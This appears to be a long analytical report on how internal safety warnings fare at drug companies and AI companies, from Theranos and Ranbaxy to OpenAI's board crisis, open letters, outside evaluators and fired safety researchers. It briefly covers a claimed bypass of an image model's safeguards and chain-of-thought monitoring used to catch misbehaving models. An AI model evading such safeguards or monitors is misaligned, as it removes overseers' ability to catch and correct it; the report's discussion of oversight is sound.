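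The FDA's power over approvals gave GSK a strong reason to repair its Cidra plant, and also a reason to hide problems there. When the FDA held up Avandamet, GSK put more than 100 people to work on the repairs. But telling the FDA about nine more mix-ups would probably have delayed the drug further. Eckard thinks this is why executives rejected her advice, and that they lost interest in the repairs once the drug was approved. A regulator could reduce this temptation by penalising companies much more heavily for problems they hide than for those they report, and by inspecting the plant again after approval.

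A tip also does little good unless an inspection follows. The FDA inspected nine of the vaccine trial's 153 sites, none of them Ventavia's, according to The Wire Science. A random choice of nine sites would have had about a 17% chance of including at least one of Ventavia's three. After Jackson's report, the agency had a reason to go to Texas, as well as photographs to compare with what it found there. The BMJ asked why it hadn't gone, and the FDA declined to comment beyond saying that it had full confidence in the data. An inspector could have examined the events within weeks and might have vindicated Ventavia. Without an inspection, people who distrusted the vaccine could assume the worst, and Jackson's supporters and critics are still arguing about what happened.

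| Case | First documented internal warning | Federal regulator told | Regulator stopped the product or testing | Main legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cidra | August 2002 | August 2003 | March 2005 | Plea agreement, October 2010 |
| Ranbaxy | October 2004 | August 2005 | September 2008 | Guilty plea, May 2013 |
| Theranos | April 2014 | September 2015 | July 2016 | Fraud convictions, 2022 |
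| Ventavia | September 2020 | September 2020 | No such action | Dismissal upheld, November 2026 |

In the first three cases, the whistleblower told a federal regulator after 10 to 17 months, and the regulator then took 10 to 37 months to stop the product or the testing. Patients were using the drugs or getting the test results throughout. The courts took much longer, so a lawsuit may deter other companies but is a poor way to protect current patients. At GSK or Ranbaxy, an executive who believed the first warning could have stopped shipments within days.

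### Warnings that stopped something

Jackson's warning led Ventavia to pause enrolment for about a week. The pause began on the day she recommended it, with no regulator involved, which suggests that her managers took at least some of her concerns seriously. She alleges that they failed to fix the problems during the pause and falsified missing data. Ventavia needed no outside approval to restart enrolment, so it could do so whether or not it had dealt with the problems she had listed.

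Pfizer handled a different kind of warning much better in 2006, when it came from an independent committee of experts monitoring a trial of torcetrapib. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the heart drug and was testing it in some 15,000 patients. Unlike Pfizer's own staff, the committee could see which patients were taking the drug. It found that 82 of them had died, compared with 51 in the other group, a difference that crossed a limit set before the trial began. On 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive praised the drug to investors. The committee told Pfizer of its finding on 2 December, and the company stopped the trial the same day.

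Nobody had to risk a career to give that warning, because the committee's members had the job of looking for harm, didn't report to the managers developing the drug, and had agreed beforehand how large a difference would be too large. Pfizer would have found it very hard to continue once independent experts had told it that patients were dying. Such a committee works best for harms that researchers can count, and it depends on the trial sites to record them honestly. If a contractor had left deaths out of its reports, the committee would have needed someone at the site to speak up.

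## What happened to internal warnings in AI and technology companies

When an internal warning fails at a US technology company, employees have no obvious equivalent of the FDA to turn to. Most have gone to directors, legislators or journalists instead.

### A research paper at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics research team. With colleagues and outside academics, she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They argued that these models pick up prejudice from their training text, use a lot of energy, and write so fluently that people may trust them too much. Google already used language models in its search engine. Studying such risks was Gebru's job, so the paper was duty speech as well as internal dissent.

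Gebru's manager approved the paper, but executives then blocked its publication, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*. They told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to an internal group. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

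Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Timnit Gebru's paper on large language models ignored relevant work, including research on making the models less biased and more efficient. He also said she had submitted it a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Members of her team replied that reviewers often approved papers at such short notice. Both sides could be right, since a company can ignore a rule until its executives dislike a paper.

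About 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting Gebru, members of Congress questioned Google, and its chief executive apologised for how the company handled her departure. The paper came out in March 2021. AIWI also credits the case with helping to establish a new, larger responsible AI unit at Google, which the team joined. But in February 2021 Google had fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

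### An image generator at Microsoft

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. The tool ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. In late 2023 he found what he thought was a way around the model's safeguards, and he saw the tool produce violent and sexualised images, sometimes from harmless requests.

Jones reported the problem to Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI. He said OpenAI didn't reply, so in December 2023 he published a letter on LinkedIn asking its directors to withdraw DALL-E 3. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers then made him delete the letter without explaining why. In January 2024 he wrote to senators, and in March he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

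OpenAI said it had investigated his report and found that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels so that it could test his concerns. Within days of the March letters, Microsoft blocked some of the requests he had complained about. It never took the product off the market. AIWI listed him as still working at Microsoft in March 2026.

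Jones got a partial fix and kept his job, a better result than most of the drug company whistleblowers had. But he had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and the company only blocked a few phrases. Unlike in most of the drug cases, one company made the model and another sold the product, so each could treat the problem as partly the other's. Companies that license a model could avoid this by agreeing in advance who has to answer an employee's report about it.

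### Child-safety research at Meta

In September 2025, two current and two former Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company suppressing research on children's safety. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about Meta's virtual reality products. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his manager ordered him to delete the recording.

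The employees also alleged that Meta had tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents in 2021. They said the company suggested involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would cover the findings, or describing the findings in vaguer terms.

Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said the employees had picked documents to support a false story. It said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That number is good evidence against a general ban on such research, but weaker evidence against the charge that lawyers and managers steered researchers away from the worst findings.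 A company can approve many studies and still block the few that worry it most.

If the researchers are right, Meta interfered with warnings at an earlier stage than Google or Microsoft did. Google's executives could read Gebru's paper before they rejected it. A researcher who is not allowed to ask children about harm has nothing to report, and one who has to write vaguely may send managers a finding too mild to act on. Haugen's leak may therefore have made it harder for her former colleagues to warn managers, even though it informed the public.

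In another Meta case, journalists obtained a 200-page document in August 2025 that permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to AIWI, Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved it, so an employee who objected internally might well have had to complain to one of the people who approved it. Meta said the passages were mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

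### Why OpenAI's board could not make its decision stick

At OpenAI, a warning about the chief executive, Sam Altman, reached the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. The board fired him on 17 November 2023. Four days later it agreed to rehire him, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Much of the detail comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late and didn't rule on the merits. So the testimony is evidence of what witnesses believed rather than a court's finding. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Altman rejected the witnesses' description of him as dishonest.

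The directors relied on Altman for information and had come to doubt what he told them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Tasha McCauley, another director, said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Senior employees had also complained to the board of "psychological abuse", according to Washington Post reporting summarised in The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*.

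Toner said the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his concerns to her. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains much of the account he gave lawyers in October 2025. He said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the three independent directors asked him for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear".

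Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of subtly retaliating after getting critical feedback from Murati. Sutskever named people who could confirm or deny parts of his account, including someone who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman, but he didn't speak to them. When a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He also recalled no discussion with other directors about speaking to them.

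Some of these claims were checkable. Sutskever believed Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go through the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's internal committee for reviewing releases. He didn't know whether the review had taken place. According to Futurism, Murati later testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the committee. If that was the same episode, her first-hand evidence supports what Sutskever told the directors. Before they acted, the directors could have looked up the committee's records and asked the lawyer concerned.

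But each person the directors asked might have told Altman, and Sutskever feared that Altman would stop the discussions. An outside law firm could have questioned witnesses in confidence and given Altman a chance to respond before the directors voted. Sutskever came to think that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". He said the process had been rushed because the directors lacked experience.

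### Why staff backed Altman

Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. But 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

The board had told staff and the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that directors felt unable to reveal that much of their evidence had come from Murati. Protecting a source is usually right, but here it left employees unable to assess the accusation. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

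Employees also had practical reasons to want Altman back. Microsoft had offered to hire them, and many hoped to sell their shares in a planned deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. According to the transcript, executives warned the board that losing Altman would destroy the company. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. She may have been right, since the nonprofit's purpose was to benefit humanity, but few employees would have found her answer reassuring.

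Some people signed the letter without trusting Altman. Sutskever himself signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien report. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety, according to SarkariForms. The signatures therefore reflected staff's expectations about OpenAI's future at least as much as their opinion of Altman.

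### The inquiry

After Altman returned, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the crisis and oversaw its work, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the previous board had removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its powers, but had not conducted a full inquiry or given him a chance to respond. It also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. The loss of trust still mattered for safety, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee the release of a dangerous model.

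Transformer noted a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. Altman was running the company again during the review, so anyone with evidence against him had to trust that he wouldn't find out they had shared it. OpenAI said many employees cooperated, and reviewing the documents didn't require anyone to come forward. But documents seldom record what an executive says in private, and private remarks were central to this dispute.

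When the review ended, OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline would have been more useful to the investigators if the company had set it up in December, when their work began.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2023, also took his concerns to the board. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He shared it with colleagues and, after a serious security incident, with a few board members. He said the human resources department gave him a formal warning for taking it to the board.

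OpenAI fired him in April 2024, along with another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo broke the story, citing one source who said the company accused both of leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, but it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him it had fired him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". It disagreed with his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

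Outsiders can't settle this without seeing how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar documents. The company also fired Izmailov over an alleged leak, and there is no public sign that he sent a memo to the board. His case fits OpenAI's account slightly better, although the two cases may have had little in common. If Aschenbrenner is right about the earlier warning, that warning may have discouraged reporting more than his dismissal did, because his colleagues would have learned that telling a director about a security problem was an offence.

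In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board. He had the expertise to judge a memo like Aschenbrenner's, but no public evidence links his appointment to it.

### How a safety team loses its influence

A company can weaken a safety team by denying it resources, without silencing or firing anyone on it. In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received close to that amount. They said executives also routinely refused its requests for extra computing power between quarterly budgets. OpenAI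 didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

One of Kahn's sources said no one had explained how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI meant to provide it evenly over four years, the team should have received about 4% in its ten months of existence (20% × 10/48), but if the company planned to provide most of it in the fourth year, it might have owed the team less than 1%. A researcher who wanted to report OpenAI for breaking its promise would have struggled to show that it had already done so.

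The team also lost its most powerful advocate when Sutskever did not return to work after the board crisis. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win it more computing power. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the crisis, while another said the team had been short from the beginning. If the five are right, Sutskever's attempt to remove Altman left his own researchers with much less influence, whether or not anyone meant to punish them.

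Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, shortly after Ilya Sutskever's departure became public. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time", and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained, which it described as integrating them more deeply across its research. Few others criticised the company publicly at the time, and Fortune (2024) linked their silence to OpenAI's exit agreements.

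Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical methods for controlling future ones. This view is defensible, since researchers can learn a lot from existing models. Chips are also scarce, and refusing a request for them is not retaliation. A team may therefore decline without any single event that it can report as wrongdoing.

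Later changes made it harder to tell who at OpenAI was responsible for safety. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, lost two leaders in less than a year. A spokesperson said OpenAI had brought safety governance under one advisory group and spread preparedness work across several teams. Spreading the work may bring safety experts closer to the people building models, but a former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised." The tester recognised the empty folder as a problem only because she knew her company had promised the pathogen test.

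Testers can also run short of time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson said its practices were still rigorous and suggested the description was unfair. At xAI, according to AIWI, the safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small might be free to raise any concern but have no time to look for problems.

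Directors could spot this kind of decline if they regularly saw what staff, chips and testing time a safety team had requested and how much executives had granted.

### AIWI's collection and the cases nobody hears about

AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and has published 22 from AI and large technology companies. Six involve named people, including Gebru, Jones, Haugen and Jack Poulson. Poulson spent about a month asking Google for clarification about a censored search engine it was secretly building for China. He then resigned and criticised the project publicly, and Google abandoned it. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and says he was put under surveillance as a result. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI describes him as still unemployed.

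When AIWI announced the collection, it said all six had tried internal channels first. Its case list records an internal first step for Gebru, Jones, Poulson and Krupski, but only external disclosure for Haugen and for Daniel Kokotajlo, whose case AIWI combines with an open letter by several AI company insiders. Trying internal channels first was therefore common in these cases, as it was among Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers, but not universal.

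In every named case, some effect on the company followed, but AIWI counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and almost any famous case will produce that. AIWI also relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies for their side. Google's decision to end its Chinese search engine is much stronger evidence that a warning worked than a critical news story would be.

The other 16 cases are the anonymous disclosures to journalists that concerned AI safety, out of 30 that AIWI tracked in *Anonymous Sources*. OpenAI accounts for six and xAI for five. Journalists cover OpenAI most closely, and its staff may be more willing to talk, so its higher count doesn't show that it has the most safety problems.

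Like the drug company cases, the collection leaves out warnings that managers acted on quietly. Suppose staff at an AI company raise 200 concerns and the company fixes 150 of them. If journalists hear about five of the other 50 and none of the 150, every public case will be a failure, even though the company fixed three-quarters of the problems. Known cases therefore probably make internal channels look worse than they are. They also leave out the other 45 concerns, which the company ignored and staff took no further.

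Even critics of the companies accept that some internal warnings may succeed without the public hearing of them. *Call on AI companies*, a post from the campaign for published whistleblowing policies, reports an "okay" impression of at least one company's system, based on conversations with individuals. If an engineer persuades her manager to delay a launch by a week, she has no reason to call a journalist, and the company has little reason to announce that the model wasn't ready.

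## Open letters, resignations and outside evaluators

An employee who thinks her company's internal channels are closed or too slow can sign an open letter, resign publicly or talk to an outside evaluator. None of these requires a regulator, which is probably one reason AI company staff have used them so often.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

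- The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through their vested equity.
- It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise these concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
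- It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle would make the most difference to the tester who found the empty folder. If her company had ignored her report, she could tell a journalist that the pathogen test never took place, even though her confidentiality agreement forbids it. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. A company could still reasonably ask who decides that the process has failed, since an employee who loses a fair argument about a launch may feel that the process failed.

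OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. OpenAI has since met parts of the first two principles by changing its exit terms and publishing its reporting policy, but it still forbids staff from revealing trade secrets, even if other processes have failed.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

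### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, many more people were willing to give their names. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of nearly a dozen companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

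An early copy of the open letter listed 1,171 signers. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 including herself, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, according to the blogger Zvi. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes a lower share from Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers at each of three companies by the number of staff LinkedIn listed for it.

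| Company | Signers on 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

The petition is weak evidence that staff will confront their employers. It was addressed to the government, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed it, while Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. An OpenAI employee would take a much bigger risk by signing a letter demanding that the company stop training its newest model.

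The mild wording also makes a signature harder to interpret. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signers who disagree about what the tools should look like and whether governments should be involved at first. The government would have learned more about what staff wanted from a more specific petition, but fewer of them would have signed it.

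It is hard to say what the petition achieved. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord falls well short of an international effort, and by then the break-in and a famous resignation had also put pressure on the companies.

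The petition's clearest effect was on how people talk about the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used its title for an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic already applies a version of this limit internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But Amodei had signed the petition, so he might well have made a similar proposal without it.

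### Safety in numbers

A company can fire one critic much more easily than 350. Suppose it is willing to lose at most k employees over an open letter and would choose them at random from the n signers. Each signer's risk of dismissal is at most k/n. If k is five, that limit is 50% with ten signers but only 1.4% with 350, the number who signed at OpenAI.

In the earlier example, the tester would speak up if she put the chance of retaliation below 14%. If signing a letter were worth as much to her as reporting, she would sign once it had 36 names, including her own, since 5/36 is just under 14%. But if all her colleagues reason the same way, nobody will sign first.

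Organisers can keep anyone from being the only public signer by collecting names privately and publishing them only when there are enough. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 names on the day it came out. Senior signers also help, because a manager would find it hard to punish a junior researcher for agreeing with the chief scientist.

Real companies would choose deliberately whom to punish. They could single out the organisers, or wait and find another reason to dismiss someone. Staff at a company with few signers are also more exposed. Zvi found xAI conspicuously missing from the list, and an employee there who signed alone would have had none of the protection that comes from signing with colleagues.

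An open letter also wouldn't help the tester much with her problem. Only six people know about the empty folder, so she can't find 36 to sign a statement about it, and disclosing it publicly would break her confidentiality agreement. Letters work best for opinions that many people share and can explain without revealing secrets.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had joined OpenAI in 2023 before moving to Anthropic. According to KJZZ, the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision to quit.

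A resignation is more convincing than a signature because the employee gives up more. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since sincere people can misjudge a risk.

He also disclosed no hidden breach. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he believes he only said in public what AI researchers say in private, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

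Colleagues' replies were therefore at least as informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling AI far more intelligent than people. He is responsible for much of that work, so he could judge its progress better than Coxon could, and he said this without resigning.

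The companies responded quickly. On 12 September Amodei urged AI developers to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. President Trump largely rejected the alarm. Ten members of the House from both parties called for legislation, citing safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Coxon's post probably affected the timing, but the post might have received far less attention without the break-in two months earlier.

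Some critics call Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people spread his post quickly, which helps explain why so many people saw it but has little bearing on whether the warning was correct.

His remaining shares in OpenAI were more awkward. At Stanford University on 9 November he agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. His critics had a point about consistency, but owning the shares didn't give him a reason to exaggerate, because he would have lost money if investors had believed his warning about OpenAI.

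Repeated resignations could make a company less cautious even as the public becomes more alarmed, because worried employees who quit can no longer object in meetings. If four people on a team of ten are worried about a launch and two of them quit, the worried share drops from 40% to 25%, or to 20% if unworried people replace them.

Coxon said at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Whether he would have is hard to judge even in hindsight. A pretraining researcher four months into a job probably couldn't have persuaded Anthropic's chief executive to call for a slowdown, but very few resignations attract 115 million views. Most people who quit should expect an outcome closer to Joe Benton's. He left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August and received much less attention.

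### How evaluators get inside

Benton's new employer, METR, offers another route, but it has no legal power to enter a company and depends on agreements that set out what its staff can see, whom they can question and what they can publish. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the incident. The two organisations published a report in late August and called their investigation brief. OpenAI also ran a pilot that embedded researchers from both organisations to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from that pilot, according to the Hindustan Times article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

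Anthropic went further in October, announcing that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware, internal tools and systems. It told its employees to share information with METR staff, except in listed categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models).

An outside evaluator working inside the company could give a tester a way to raise a safety concern in ordinary conversation. If a METR researcher at the next desk asks to see the pathogen results, the tester can answer that the folder is empty. Answering is part of her job, and she doesn't have to accuse anyone, file a report or go over her manager's head. The evaluator understands why the missing results matter, doesn't report to the executive who approved the release and may be able to publish the finding.

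Speaking up therefore takes less effort and courage, and is more likely to change something. Evaluators also benefit because, like the inspectors at Theranos, they can miss a lot if nobody tells them where to look.

OpenAI's version is more limited. On 12 September Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results), a narrower project than the survey it had proposed.

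None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If the tester worked there, the evaluators might never ask about her folder, because nobody had asked them to check which of the promised tests the company had run.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, six Apollo researchers will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. The researchers can't publish anything based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the researchers can say so and explain how that limits their conclusions.

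This rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do real damage. It would work well for reports of an empty folder if Apollo's researchers could open the folder themselves, but badly for reports of a spoken instruction to hurry a test, which leaves no record and which only the company could confirm.

A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can offer less access next time, so the evaluator may soften its criticism to protect future work. Publishing the terms of access helps, because outsiders can see whether the terms get worse after a critical report.

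### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 showed how risky such conversations could be, or at least appear, for employees.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led an influential paper on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Researchers read this text to catch misbehaving models. Both men helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, Korbak as the main technical contact for METR. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made famous. The three say they warned colleagues that new model designs could make AI more capable but much harder to monitor.

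In September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about such a design in OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

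The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak recalled hearing that he had breached OpenAI's trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". Balesni described a similar complaint about his outside contacts. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

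On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and its internal safety bodies. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had acted within "the working norms of the time". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations.

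OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In a statement to NPR, the company said that the three had broken its policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said that it forgave good-faith mistakes, agreed with the letter's recommendations and generally kept individual employment matters private.

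The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they allegedly broke. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom and why this justified firing them. The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

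The public facts fit both accounts. Disappearing messages would help someone hide a leak, but security-conscious people also use them for ordinary conversations. In this case, they may have erased the evidence that could have settled the question. OpenAI had allowed Greenblatt's employer to examine its records, so talking to him could have been part of the job or a serious breach, depending on what they discussed.

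OpenAI's written policy gives its position some support, because it lists the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. If the three discussed confidential work on Signal, they may have broken that rule even if they leaked nothing about Astra. But if dozens of colleagues also used Signal to talk to evaluators, with their managers' knowledge, and OpenAI fired only three outspoken critics, the rule would look like a pretext. If the three passed on details of an unreleased model's design, most companies would have dismissed them, and Anthropic's more generous rule wouldn't have protected them either.

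All three researchers objected to the evaluator agreements that OpenAI signed in November. Balesni said that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. Wang had already warned that employees might be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

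### What a clear rule would say

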